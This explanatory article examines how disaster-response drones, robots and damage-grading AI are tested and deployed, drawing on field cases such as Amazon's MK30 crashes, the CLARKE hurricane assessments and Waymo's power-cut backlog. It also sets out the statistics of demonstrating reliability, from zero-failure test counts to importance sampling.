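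Agency exercises usually rely more on observers and on a discussion immediately afterwards, called a *hot wash*. The planners then write a report. Under FEMA's method, evaluators grade a capability on a four-level scale, from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". A chief can use these grades to decide where to spend next year's training budget, but they are too coarse to measure whether a new detector saves two minutes per casualty. Participants also cannot report what they did not notice, such as a frozen status display, so evaluators need the machine's logs as well.

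### Practice, proof and display

An agency that stages a tornado, as Oklahoma did in its Lightning Strike exercise in April 2026, usually wants its people to practise. Trainers therefore help a crew that is stuck, skip a scripted event when everyone is already overloaded, and repeat the part that went wrong. This is good teaching, but it distorts any measurement of performance.

Skipping a planned failure for struggling crews can greatly inflate the measured recovery rate. Suppose half the crews are struggling when a planned radio failure is due. Struggling crews would recover from it 40% of the time and the rest 80% of the time. The true average is 60%. If a controller spares the struggling crews out of kindness, the exercise records 80%, even though nobody has falsified anything. The report should therefore list the injects that controllers skipped and the help they gave.

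Measuring performance during an exercise makes it less useful as training. A crew that gets no help may spend half an hour failing in the same way, while the dozens of people waiting for its information learn nothing. To compare two drones fairly, planners have to repeat the same scene, which soon bores experienced crews. They also have to keep the script secret, although explaining a difficult step beforehand is often the best way to teach it.

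Some exercises are also meant to impress an audience. RoboScout staged the Virginia crash in front of emergency crews, police officers and military representatives to show what its system could do. The drones and robot dogs had ten minutes to examine two dozen casualties before the medics went in with their tablets. RoboScout had also worked with US Army medics in a separate scenario at the 2025 contest, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*. Battelle, the organisation behind DART, also took part in that year's demonstrations and reports high praise from the medics who tried its system. The praise suggests that medics would be willing to use the system, but it isn't evidence that they reached anyone sooner. Teams also have little reason to cut their own radio link during a demonstration for future customers.

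Agencies can test and train a crew on the same day if they test first. The crew runs the scene once without help and with unexpected failures. Trainers then review the recording with the crew and run the scene again, giving as much coaching as the crew needs. Only the first run counts as evidence, but the second is better training because everyone has just seen what went wrong.

The same approach could more fairly compare how medics perform with and without robots. Eight pairs of medics would each search two equally difficult scenes, one with the robots and one without. Half the pairs would start with the robots, and each scene would be searched equally often with and without them. In half of the runs with robots, a controller would cut the medics' display without warning after five minutes. This would take 16 runs, two fewer than DARPA scheduled with medics at the final.

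## Records from real disasters and accidents

A fire service has to rely on field reports, accident files and news stories to learn how drones and robots behave in a real emergency. These records cover conditions that a staged disaster cannot safely reproduce, such as a reactor that might explode or a week without proper sleep.

### A valve in a burnt-out chemical plant

*Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at a German chemical plant used a robot to open a valve beside a reactor that could explode. A fire had damaged the plant in November 2024, and two weeks later the reactor turned out to contain a highly explosive gas that a shock could set off. The plant halted production and kept people about 200 metres away. The team had to open the valve to let in an inert gas and make the reactor safe, but turning it could itself cause an explosion.

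The team chose a Telemax Hybrid, a ground robot small enough to carry up the building's narrow staircase. They rehearsed on a similar valve in another building and found that the robot could reach it only by raising itself on its flippers, which might tip it over. The plant's workshop therefore made an extension for the arm, with a loop of stiff metal rope at the end. The loop only had to catch the lever, so the operators did not need to position the arm exactly. They fixed the tool firmly to the gripper, because dropping it could have set off the gas.

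The operators worked from more than 200 metres away, using the manufacturer's own radio through two repeaters on the roofs of nearby buildings. This radio carried only basic video and commands. The Technical University of Darmstadt had built the robot a sensor box with a lidar, depth and thermal cameras, and software to help the operator explore. The team left the box behind because it needed Wi-Fi, which they could not set up over that distance in the time available, and because it had no protection against corrosive fumes or firefighting water.

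The robot took about ten minutes to reach the valve, driving by its own lights around debris and metal hanging from the ceiling. A member of the plant's crisis team watched the video and pointed out the right reactor and valve. The operators then hooked the lever and opened the valve. The fire brigade had planned to fly a drone inside to give the operators a second view, but aborted the flight because the radio signal did not penetrate the building. Another drone, outside, filmed a flowmeter that confirmed the gas was flowing.

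The software's designers had made it depend on a good link, although it would have been most useful on a poor one. Lichtenfeld and colleagues point out that the team knew where the reactor was, so the robot could have driven there by following waypoints. Even a slow radio could have carried these if the robot planned the route on board, but the manufacturer's closed interface prevented this. Lichtenfeld and colleagues suggest portable networks that crews can set up quickly and cheap, expendable sensor modules. They also expect ordinary object detectors to do worse in such places, because training data rarely includes burnt or deformed objects.

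The mission is good evidence that plain teleoperation can do valuable work over a low-bandwidth but steady link. It provides little evidence about losing the link, because the robot's radio kept working. If the radio had failed with the loop around the lever, the result would have depended on whether someone had set the arm to freeze or let go.

### Damage grades after two hurricanes

CLARKE, developed at Texas A&M University, is the damage-grading model in the hurricane workflow described earlier. According to Manzini and colleagues, it is one of only two drone-based damage assessment systems known to have operated in real disasters. Nearly all the published evidence about it comes from its developers.

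Drone crews collect more imagery than they can send or anyone can inspect. *Wireless Network Demands of Data Products from Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023) reports that nine teams flew 34 missions in the first four days after Hurricane Ian in 2022 and collected 636 gigabytes, or about 19 gigabytes per mission. Sending the data from an average mission over a steady 10-megabit-per-second connection would take more than four hours. The teams had access to six wireless networks but still had to carry the data to the nearest working emergency centre. *Quantitative Data Analysis* (2023) reports that crews at Ian often had to pause flights because crewed aircraft were in the area.

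In 2024, CLARKE graded 415 buildings after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in about 18 minutes of computing time, according to Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*. But the imagery took about a day to reach the researchers who ran the model, which is roughly as long as the time they hope CLARKE will save. In their study of the two hurricanes, Manzini and colleagues list what they received:

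| Place | Aircraft | Width of ground per pixel | Size as sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branford, Florida (Debby) | Drone | 4.5 cm | 14.1 GB |
| Mayo, Florida (Helene) | Drone | 1.65 cm | 7.0 GB |
| Dekle Beach, Florida (Helene) | Drone | 25.3 cm | 0.015 GB |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania (remnants of Debby) | Crewed aircraft | 9–11 cm | 456 GB |

At Dekle Beach, as mentioned earlier, the crew shrank the map to send it over a weak connection. The researchers judged CLARKE's grades for that map invalid and did not pass them on. They received the full-resolution map after the field teams had left, and 82.6% of the buildings then got a different grade. Moving the building outlines to their correct positions also changed 39.1% of the grades. These percentages match 38 and 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines the researchers moved, so they probably describe a single small settlement.

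Later accounts both understate and overstate these results. Manzini, Perali and Murphy write that misplaced outlines reduced performance by at least 39.1%, but a changed grade does not show which grade was right. Their total of 415 buildings appears to include Dekle Beach, because the amount of Helene imagery they report equals the combined amount for the two Helene maps in the table. If so, emergency managers never received some of those grades during the response.

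Before the hurricanes, the developers tested CLARKE on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were absent from its training data. They used the *F1 score*, which combines two measures for each damage grade:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of buildings the model puts in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of buildings in that category that it correctly identifies. Suppose 12 buildings are destroyed, and the model marks 10 as destroyed, of which 6 really are. Precision is 60%, recall is 50% and F1 is about 0.55. CLARKE's average F1 over the five categories was 0.554, well above the 0.175 for random guessing, but it still made many mistakes in new places. It also did poorly in Pennsylvania, probably because its training data contained no mountains.

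During the hurricanes, the researchers inspected every result by hand before delivering it. Manzini and colleagues say their study of the deployment does not measure accuracy, and Manzini, Perali and Murphy say nobody has yet measured the system's effect on the response. In *AI Decision Support for Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*, Manzini and Gottron say the team is now comparing drone data from Hurricane Ian with FEMA's damage assessments, which should be a much better check than looking at the same pictures again.

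The team also had difficulty getting the grades to people who could use them. During the response to Debby, it sent maps and data files that were hard to use without mapping software, and the emergency centre's only mapping specialist was soon overloaded. The team therefore added PDFs and simple tables with street addresses, which an ordinary laptop can open.

The emergency workers who trained on CLARKE showed little interest in its accuracy. Of the 91 who attended a formal course, only one asked about evaluation. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use it in the next hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no. In *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data*, Manzini told Data-Smart City Solutions that emergency managers in Florida would accept 50% accuracy if they had the results within a day.

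Whether 50% is useful depends on how many buildings are damaged. In the May 2026 exercise described earlier, a newer version of CLARKE graded about 83% of buildings correctly, but only 31 of the 320 had any damage, so marking every building as undamaged would have been right about 90% of the time. That would be useless to rescuers, who need to know how many damaged buildings the model finds and how many intact ones it flags by mistake. The exercise had too few damaged buildings to measure this well.

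In the same exercise, CLARKE marked 35.3% of road length as damaged, when the true figure was about 5%. Shadows, trees, dark tar and misplaced road lines caused errors, and Manzini and colleagues conclude that the road component is not ready for use. Yet Manzini and Gottron say that emergency managers had already received and used its road assessments in 2024. A false report of a destroyed road could send an ambulance on a long detour, and the error might go unnoticed without a later check.

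According to Manzini and Gottron, CLARKE can now run offline on a standard laptop and produce results in under ten minutes. A crew could then send a short table of addresses instead of a huge map, which would remove most of the delay. But the people checking the results at Dekle Beach had built the model and could recognise when its grades were invalid, while a tired crew member might have sent the invalid grades on.

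### Pilots who never caught up on sleep

Most of what is known about fatigue among disaster drone crews comes from a study of 16 experienced pilots at Hurricane Harvey in 2017 and at the Kilauea eruption and Hurricane Michael in 2018. *Best Practices to Reduce Fatigue in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems Pilots* (Peres, Murphy and Mehta, 2023) reports that all of them showed fatigue early in the deployment, despite regular shifts and sleep, and never really recovered. After a day at Harvey, pilots were as impaired as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, which is above the US limit of 0.04% for pilots of crewed aircraft.

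*Water, lava, and wind* describes how researchers joined the pilot teams and looked for measurements that would not interrupt their work. Pilots often arrived tired after a long drive, so a test on arrival would understate how much their performance had dropped unless the researchers had also tested them at home after a normal night's sleep.

Peres and colleagues also describe an overnight exercise in which *skill-based errors* (slips in tasks a person knows how to do) became more common as the night went on. The errors they plot were in handling data, so the exercise is only indirect evidence that tired pilots crash more often. No rested crew did the same tasks at the same hours, so darkness or harder tasks later in the night could explain some of the increase.

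Data errors still matter because a crew that comes back without its pictures has to fly the mission again, which tires everyone further. Peres and colleagues recommend checking the data after every flight. They also suggest that pilots and observers swap roles between flights, that leaders keep one squad in reserve for night work, and that only the most experienced pilots try new equipment. The advice is sensible, but it comes from general research and field experience rather than a comparison of crews that did and did not follow it.

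The effect of fatigue probably depends on the mission. A mapping drone follows a stored route and needs little attention once it is flying, while a search pilot has to watch both the aircraft and the pictures. A detector could do some of that work for a tired searcher, but fatigue may also make the searcher less likely to notice when the detector misses someone.

### A power cut and too many questions

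Remote staff can also become overloaded when a disaster affects many machines at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the taxis, said it was looking into the incident.

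This can happen quickly. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 per minute. At 10 requests per minute, almost nobody waits. If a power cut raises the rate to 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait seven and a half minutes. Planners who based staffing on an ordinary day would not foresee this delay.

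Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The cars would then request help less often, but people would check fewer decisions when conditions are unusual. An operator of rescue drones would face the same choice if a mobile network failure made every drone request help at once. Waiting for an answer is harder for a hovering drone than for a stopped taxi because hovering drains the battery.

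### Motors off at 217 feet

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone takes off, flies and lands by itself. On 16 December 2024 two of them fell out of the sky within minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Bloomberg reconstructed the crashes from documents of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and from people familiar with the matter. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries its account:

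1. A software update made the drones' lidar, which measures height above the ground, easier for rain to confuse.
2. Shortly before 10 a.m., the first drone dropped a package at a mock house and flew back to its landing pad through light rain.
3. At 217 feet (66 metres), false lidar readings led the software to conclude that the drone had landed, and it switched off all six propellers.
4. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet.

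Without air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes a little under four seconds, so a remote operator would have had almost no time to step in. The crashes destroyed at least the first drone but injured no one.

Later reports disagree about the rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which copies the probable cause from the board's records, gives it as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", with no mention of rain. A weather station can miss a light shower, so the accounts may be compatible. But the evidence that the software update was a cause is much stronger than the evidence for rain.

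Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that pressed in when it touched the ground. Its software registered a landing only if at least two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two prongs) indicated one. A single false lidar reading at 217 feet would therefore not have registered as a landing, as long as the prongs were working. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30.

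Amazon called Bloomberg's report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It also said that it had found other ways to replace the missing sensors' function and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. Amazon is right that prongs can fail too, since a stuck one might keep the propellers turning after a landing. But at Pendleton, a second reading from any working, independent sensor would probably have kept the motors on.

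Both aircraft carried the same software and lidar into the same conditions, so they shared almost exactly the same weakness, as in the earlier calculation of safeguards that fail together. Adding another drone would not have made up for the lack of another kind of sensor.

OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction". A program wrote that summary, and the OECD says that entries do not represent its official views. No account of the investigation identifies a learned component as the cause, and a lidar with an ordinary touchdown rule could fail the same way without machine learning. Learned software may have played some part, since Amazon declined to explain how its altitude system works. Still, the crashes are better evidence about software updates and missing backups than about machine learning.

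They also show that a software change can make earlier test results misleading. DroneDJ (2025) reports that the update increased the lidar's sensitivity. Any successful flights in rain before then would have relied on a sensor that behaved differently. Amazon paused commercial deliveries in January 2025, saying dust in Arizona could also disturb the altitude readings. The FAA approved changes to the altitude system in March, and deliveries resumed in April.

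### Cranes and cables

MK30s had further accidents, most of them unrelated to rain. On 1 October 2025, two of the drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, in calm, clear weather. According to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the board's files, Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops at about 6:58 a.m. and saw no obstacles, workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the next scan was not due until around midday.

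The crane operator felt the first drone hit at 9:49. The second left Amazon's base at 9:56 and crashed at 9:58. Amazon could have prevented the second collision without better obstacle detection by holding flights in the area when it lost contact with the first drone. The search planner of Srivastava and colleagues similarly treats a missing robot as evidence of a hazard. Rescue services need a rule like this because a disaster can put new obstacles on a route that was clear an hour ago.

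Drones have also hit thin cables. According to FLYING, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025 as it climbed away from a customer's garden, and made an automatic emergency landing. A year later, another hit a fibre-optic cable during take-off in Huntington Woods, Michigan, lost a propeller and came down on a garage, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. A drone descending towards flood victims would face the same danger, probably with more loose wires nearby.

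In February 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Ryan reports in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* that Amazon was still looking for the cause. The crash does not belong in a count of weather or link failures unless an investigator finds that one of these caused it.

Other accidents occurred during stress tests. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 flight at Pendleton to test the MK30's emergency landing. Staff had put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30, which was substantially damaged in a collision. FLYING also mentions two drones that collided in September 2024 during tests with a failed engine. A company that tests its drones harshly on closed ground will have more accidents of this kind, so a simple crash count could make a careful company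 look worse than a careless one.

### Jamming in war

Far more drones have been lost in the war in Ukraine than in any disaster. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a Ukrainian quadcopter survived about three flights on average in the first months of the war, and a fixed-wing drone about six. If the risk was the same on every flight, Ukraine lost a quadcopter on about one flight in three. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025) estimates that 60% to 80% of small attack drones failed to reach their targets.

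Jamming of control links and satellite positioning was a major reason, but these figures also include gunfire, technical faults and pilot error, so they are not rates of link loss. They are also estimates for military missions, in which an enemy is trying to stop the drone and, unlike a storm, can target the frequency its pilot is using.

Makers of drones that steer themselves over the last stretch advertise much higher success rates under jamming. The approach makes sense because jamming near the target can't block commands the drone doesn't need. But the makers' figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many drones took off, how strong the jamming was and whether ordinary drones flew against the same targets. The war is good evidence that rescue crews should expect to lose both radio and positioning if someone is jamming them, but it offers much less guidance on how often either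 will fail in a flood.

### The flights that nobody counts

None of these disaster and accident records gives a failure rate for bad weather. Amazon says its drones fly nearly 6,000 times a day, according to Mint, or about 2.2 million times a year if that pace continues. A dozen crashes in a year would be fewer than one in 180,000 flights. But the flight figure comes from the company, and a total for all weather is of little use for estimating the crash rate in rain. If drones with the updated software had flown 10 times at Pendleton in similar conditions, two crashes would mean a loss rate of 20%, compared with 0.2% if they had flown 1,000 times.

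The number of accidents is also uncertain. The NTSB classed the cable strike in Waco as a "non-action event" and did not investigate it, so anyone counting the board's investigations would miss it. Amazon reported the strike, and the press obtained a video. A rescue drone that hits a cable over an evacuated street may have no witnesses, and its crew may replace the propeller and keep flying without reporting the strike.

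Successful missions are also more likely to become published reports. A team that turns back at a staircase may have less reason to write about its mission than one that opens a valve and prevents an explosion. CLARKE's record is selective in a different way, because Florida's crews flew where the state needed them and the researchers used only the maps that suited the model.

Crews also choose when to fly. Suppose a squad plans 40 missions in strong wind, cancels the 30 windiest and flies the other 10 without an accident. Its log would show a perfect record in strong wind, although the squad had avoided the conditions most likely to bring a drone down. Cancelling those flights was good judgement, but a buyer who saw only the log could overestimate the drone's reliability in strong wind. The squad would need to record cancelled flights and the reasons for them too.

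Without a comparison group, even complete records of one system cannot show whether it helped. The German team had no second reactor on which to test its sensor box, and nobody should withhold help from disaster victims to create a control group. Damage assessments, however, can still be compared fairly after a disaster. Emergency services could give the stored imagery from Debby and Helene to two groups of trained assessors, one with CLARKE's grades and one without, and compare both groups' assessments with ground inspections. They should also show the assessors the shrunken map of Dekle Beach to find out whether people who did not build the model would reject its grades.

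## How many tests it takes to show reliability

Even a rescue service that logged every flight, including the cancelled ones, could easily overestimate its drones' reliability if it saw no failures. If a drone flies 20 missions in strong wind without a failure, its true failure rate in such wind could still be almost 14%.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then n runs in a row are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that would give such a record only a 5% chance:

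(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n. Showing 90% reliability takes 29 runs without a failure, 99% takes 299 and 99.9% takes 2,995.

These run counts assume no failures, so a reliable drone can miss the target through bad luck. A drone that fails once in 1,000 runs on average fails a tenth as often as the 99% claim allows, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. A plan that allows one failure takes 473 runs, and the testers have to choose it before they start. If they instead keep adding runs after each failure until the results are good enough, a bad drone gets extra chances to pass.

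The testers also have to decide what counts as a run. A camera that takes 30 frames per second produces 299 frames in just under ten seconds, but ten seconds of good video cannot show that a detector is 99% reliable. Similarly, twenty flights in one afternoon's drizzle may be closer to one test of drizzle than to twenty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) treats each decision by a classifier as one run, but notes that successive decisions may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a separate probability for a failure that follows another failure.

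Salako and Muhammad also show that even a cautious estimate can be too optimistic if it is based on a log that records only that the software failed, without separating false alarms from missed dangers. A search crew should therefore count missed people and false alarms separately.

### Airliners and driverless cars

When the required failure rate is tiny, testing takes too long to show that a system meets it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes this argument using a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. On average, testers would wait more than a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

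Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Even if a slower system were tested at 1,000 times its normal speed, finding the last of 17 faults would take 42 years.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

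Bishop (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, on a mailing list for safety engineers, that testers could count crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will still protect passengers. About a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016), answering under the same title, added that this works only if the cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often. A rescue service could similarly count near misses with obstacles, but some failures have no near misses. A drone that switches off its motors in mid-air, as Amazon's did, may give no warning.

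In 2025 Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "silly" on the same list, because 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use, and that a large fleet can build up its record only after mass use is allowed.

That record can become very informative. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The figures imply about three such crashes, so this is not a zero-failure record by that measure. The miles also come from cities with no appreciable snow. Waymo uses a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, to decide whether to release its software, and uses the mileage as a later check.

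Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which an operator starts with a limited deployment and expands it as its record of failure-free operation grows. A fire service, for example, might first fly a small drone over empty ground in light wind. A drone used this way does not need to be as reliable as an airliner, so a few hundred runs can provide useful evidence if they cover the relevant weather.

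### Sixty combinations

If engineers divide the conditions into five wind bands, four kinds of precipitation (none, drizzle, heavy rain and snow) and three link states (good, intermittent and lost), they have 60 combinations to test. To show 99% reliability in each one separately, they need 60 × 299 = 17,940 runs without a failure, or about two and a half years of testing at 20 flights a day. Even this is optimistic, because a drone that fails once in 1,000 runs would fail about 18 times in that many runs.

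Engineers can cut the number of runs by *pooling*, which treats all 60 combinations as one population. Then 299 clean runs are enough, or about five per combination. But five clean runs in one combination cannot rule out a failure rate of 45% there. Suppose the drone fails on 40% of runs in heavy rain with strong gusts and an intermittent link, and never in the other 59 combinations. Its average failure rate is 0.7%, so the pooled claim of 99% reliability is true. In a flood where half the missions take place in that combination, the drone would fail on 20% of all missions.

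Driverless cars' average safety results can differ widely from their results in individual cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, the cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers, though the sample there was small.

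Physical models can also reduce the number of test runs. Drag rises with wind speed, so a drone that can hold its position in the strongest wind band should also hold it in the weaker ones. Testing only the strongest band leaves 12 combinations and 3,588 runs. The same reasoning would fail for the radio, because a drone can pass a test with the link cut and still fail with an intermittent one, as in the earlier rover example.

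Engineers may also have evidence from before the test, such as a simple, well-checked safety monitor. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine such evidence with clean runs through *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. After n clean runs, the confidence that the failure rate is below a required limit p is at least

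θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If the goal is for driverless cars to be 100 times better than human drivers, a prior confidence of 90% reduces Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles to 69 million, while a prior confidence of 10% raises it to 476 million.

For a drone with a required limit of 1% and a design goal of 0.1%, the same formula gives 83 clean runs at a prior confidence of 90%, 326 at 50% and 569 at 10%. Engineers who claim a prior confidence of 90% when their evidence justifies only 50% will stop after 83 runs, believing they have reached 95% confidence when they have reached only 68%.

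### After a software update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a 2021 report, accepts old test results as support for a reliability claim only if the software version is the same. Updates can introduce new failures, as with Amazon's crashes at Pendleton after a lidar update. Retraining can be an even broader change, because it may alter every part of a network. A detector retrained on hazy pictures might find more people in haze but fewer in snow.

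Discarding all earlier runs after a small change would waste evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of it an assessor can keep. After 69 million clean miles with the old version, an assessor who is 99% sure that the new one is no worse needs another 19 million. An assessor who is only 80% sure needs 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch, because testing of the old version began with strong evidence that it met its design goal, while the new one has only a fairly weak assurance that it is no worse.

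*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this approach to a change of season. In its example, an assessor is 90% sure that a car is at least as safe in summer as in winter, but 1,000 clean winter runs replace only about 120 summer ones. A drone's summer flights would count for much less in its first winter storm, because nobody could reasonably be 90% sure that it is at least as safe in the storm as in summer.

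*Regression tests* can give evidence that a new version is no worse than the old one. Engineers repeat the old tests, especially those that once caused failures, and compare the two versions case by case. The tests have to include the conditions that the change might affect. If an update makes a drone crash on one in five rainy flights, 14 rainy flights have a 96% chance of exposing the problem, but dry flights won't expose it. Engineers can replay recorded video to test a new detector, but a recording is less useful for testing a new flight controller, because the new controller would have flown the drone along a different path and the camera would have recorded different video.

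### Searching for failures

Engineers can also look for failures instead of waiting for them, using *fault injection*, which means deliberately adding a fault such as a false sensor reading or a badly timed command. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested their research group's search-and-rescue system, Drone Response, this way in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*. Their program ran 11,160 simulated missions in 248 hours. It changed flight modes at awkward moments and disturbed the satellite positioning, and 77 of the runs failed.

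Chambers and colleagues traced these to 11 kinds of failure. Eight were genuine faults, and three were mistakes in the rules for judging a run. The developers had found only one of the eight faults in 18 months, despite hundreds of real flights. Another of the eight could make the drone ignore a pilot trying to take over during take-off. The drone ignored the command in all 20 runs when it came within the first second, in 65% of runs when it came between one and five seconds, and in no runs when it came later.

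The testers chose how often each disturbance occurred, so the 77 failures do not mean that the system would fail on 0.7% of real missions. For example, real pilots may hardly ever take over in the first second of take-off.

Adaptive stress testing also searches for failures, but favours likely ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives a reinforcement-learning program control of the disturbances in a simulator, such as the wind at each moment. The program learns to cause a failure with the most probable sequence of disturbances it can find. Suppose a drone crashes after either one extreme gust, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The three gusts together have a probability of 1 in 1,000, so the search should settle on them.

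This calculation treats the gusts as independent, as Lee and colleagues do for disturbances in general, but in a storm one gust makes another more likely. If each gust after the first has a probability of 1 in 2, the sequence has a probability of 1 in 40. A poor wind model can therefore make a common failure look rare. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. A second version of the method finds cases where a new system fails but an older one does not, which would make it a good addition to regression tests.

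*Importance sampling* can turn a search into a failure rate. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then give each result a weight to correct for this. Suppose severe gusts occur on 1 flight in 1,000, but engineers include them in 500 of 1,000 simulated flights. The drone crashes on 100 of those 500 and on none of the calm ones. Each gusty flight gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is

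100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

Ordinary sampling would produce one crash per 5,000 simulated flights on average, so 1,000 flights would probably show none.

The estimate depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. Each calm flight has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so one crash among the 500 calm flights would raise the estimate elevenfold, to about 1 in 450. The estimate depends just as much on the assumed frequency of severe gusts. If they really occur on 1 flight in 100, the crash rate is 1 in 500.

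Long missions are even harder to test because disturbances can combine in many ways. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) addresses this by making the sampling depend on the system's current state. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that first finds the region where failures are likely, then concentrates tests there and puts a statistical limit on the failure probability.

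| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs in representative conditions | Upper limit on the failure rate | Needs many runs |
| Fault injection | Examples of failure | Testers choose how often faults occur |
| Adaptive stress testing | A likely path to failure | Depends on the probabilities of disturbances |
| Importance sampling | Estimate of the failure rate | Can miss failures outside the targeted conditions |

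Contests for test-generating programs also reward finding examples of unsafe flights. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses one such contest as its case study. The contest scores programs on how close they bring a simulated drone to box-shaped obstacles and how varied their tests are. A program could score very well without showing how often the drone would hit anything on a real mission.

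### When simulated runs count

By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues. If simulated miles counted the same as real ones, that would be 36 times Kalra and Paddock's requirement. Engineers disagree about how much simulated miles should count.

Chambers and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for simulation, since their simulator exposed faults that real flights had not. They tried to reproduce six of the faults on a real drone and succeeded with four. They blamed one of the mismatches on the simulator.

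These flights tested only one of the two ways a simulator can be wrong. It can produce failures that never happen in reality, which wastes engineers' time, or it can miss real failures, which is much worse because a clean simulated record is then misleading. If a simulator does not model water getting into a pressure sensor, a million clean runs provide no evidence about that failure. After only 30 clean real flights in rain, its rate could still be 9.5%.

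Before simulated bad-weather runs can count towards a reliability claim, engineers should therefore compare each part of the simulator with real measurements:

| Model | What should match reality | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | How often the detector misses people and the lidar gives false readings | Pictures that look rainy |
| Radio | How long outages last, and how they change with terrain and weather | The average share of messages delivered |
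| Sensors | The size and timing of errors, and how often several sensors fail together | Independent random noise in each sensor |

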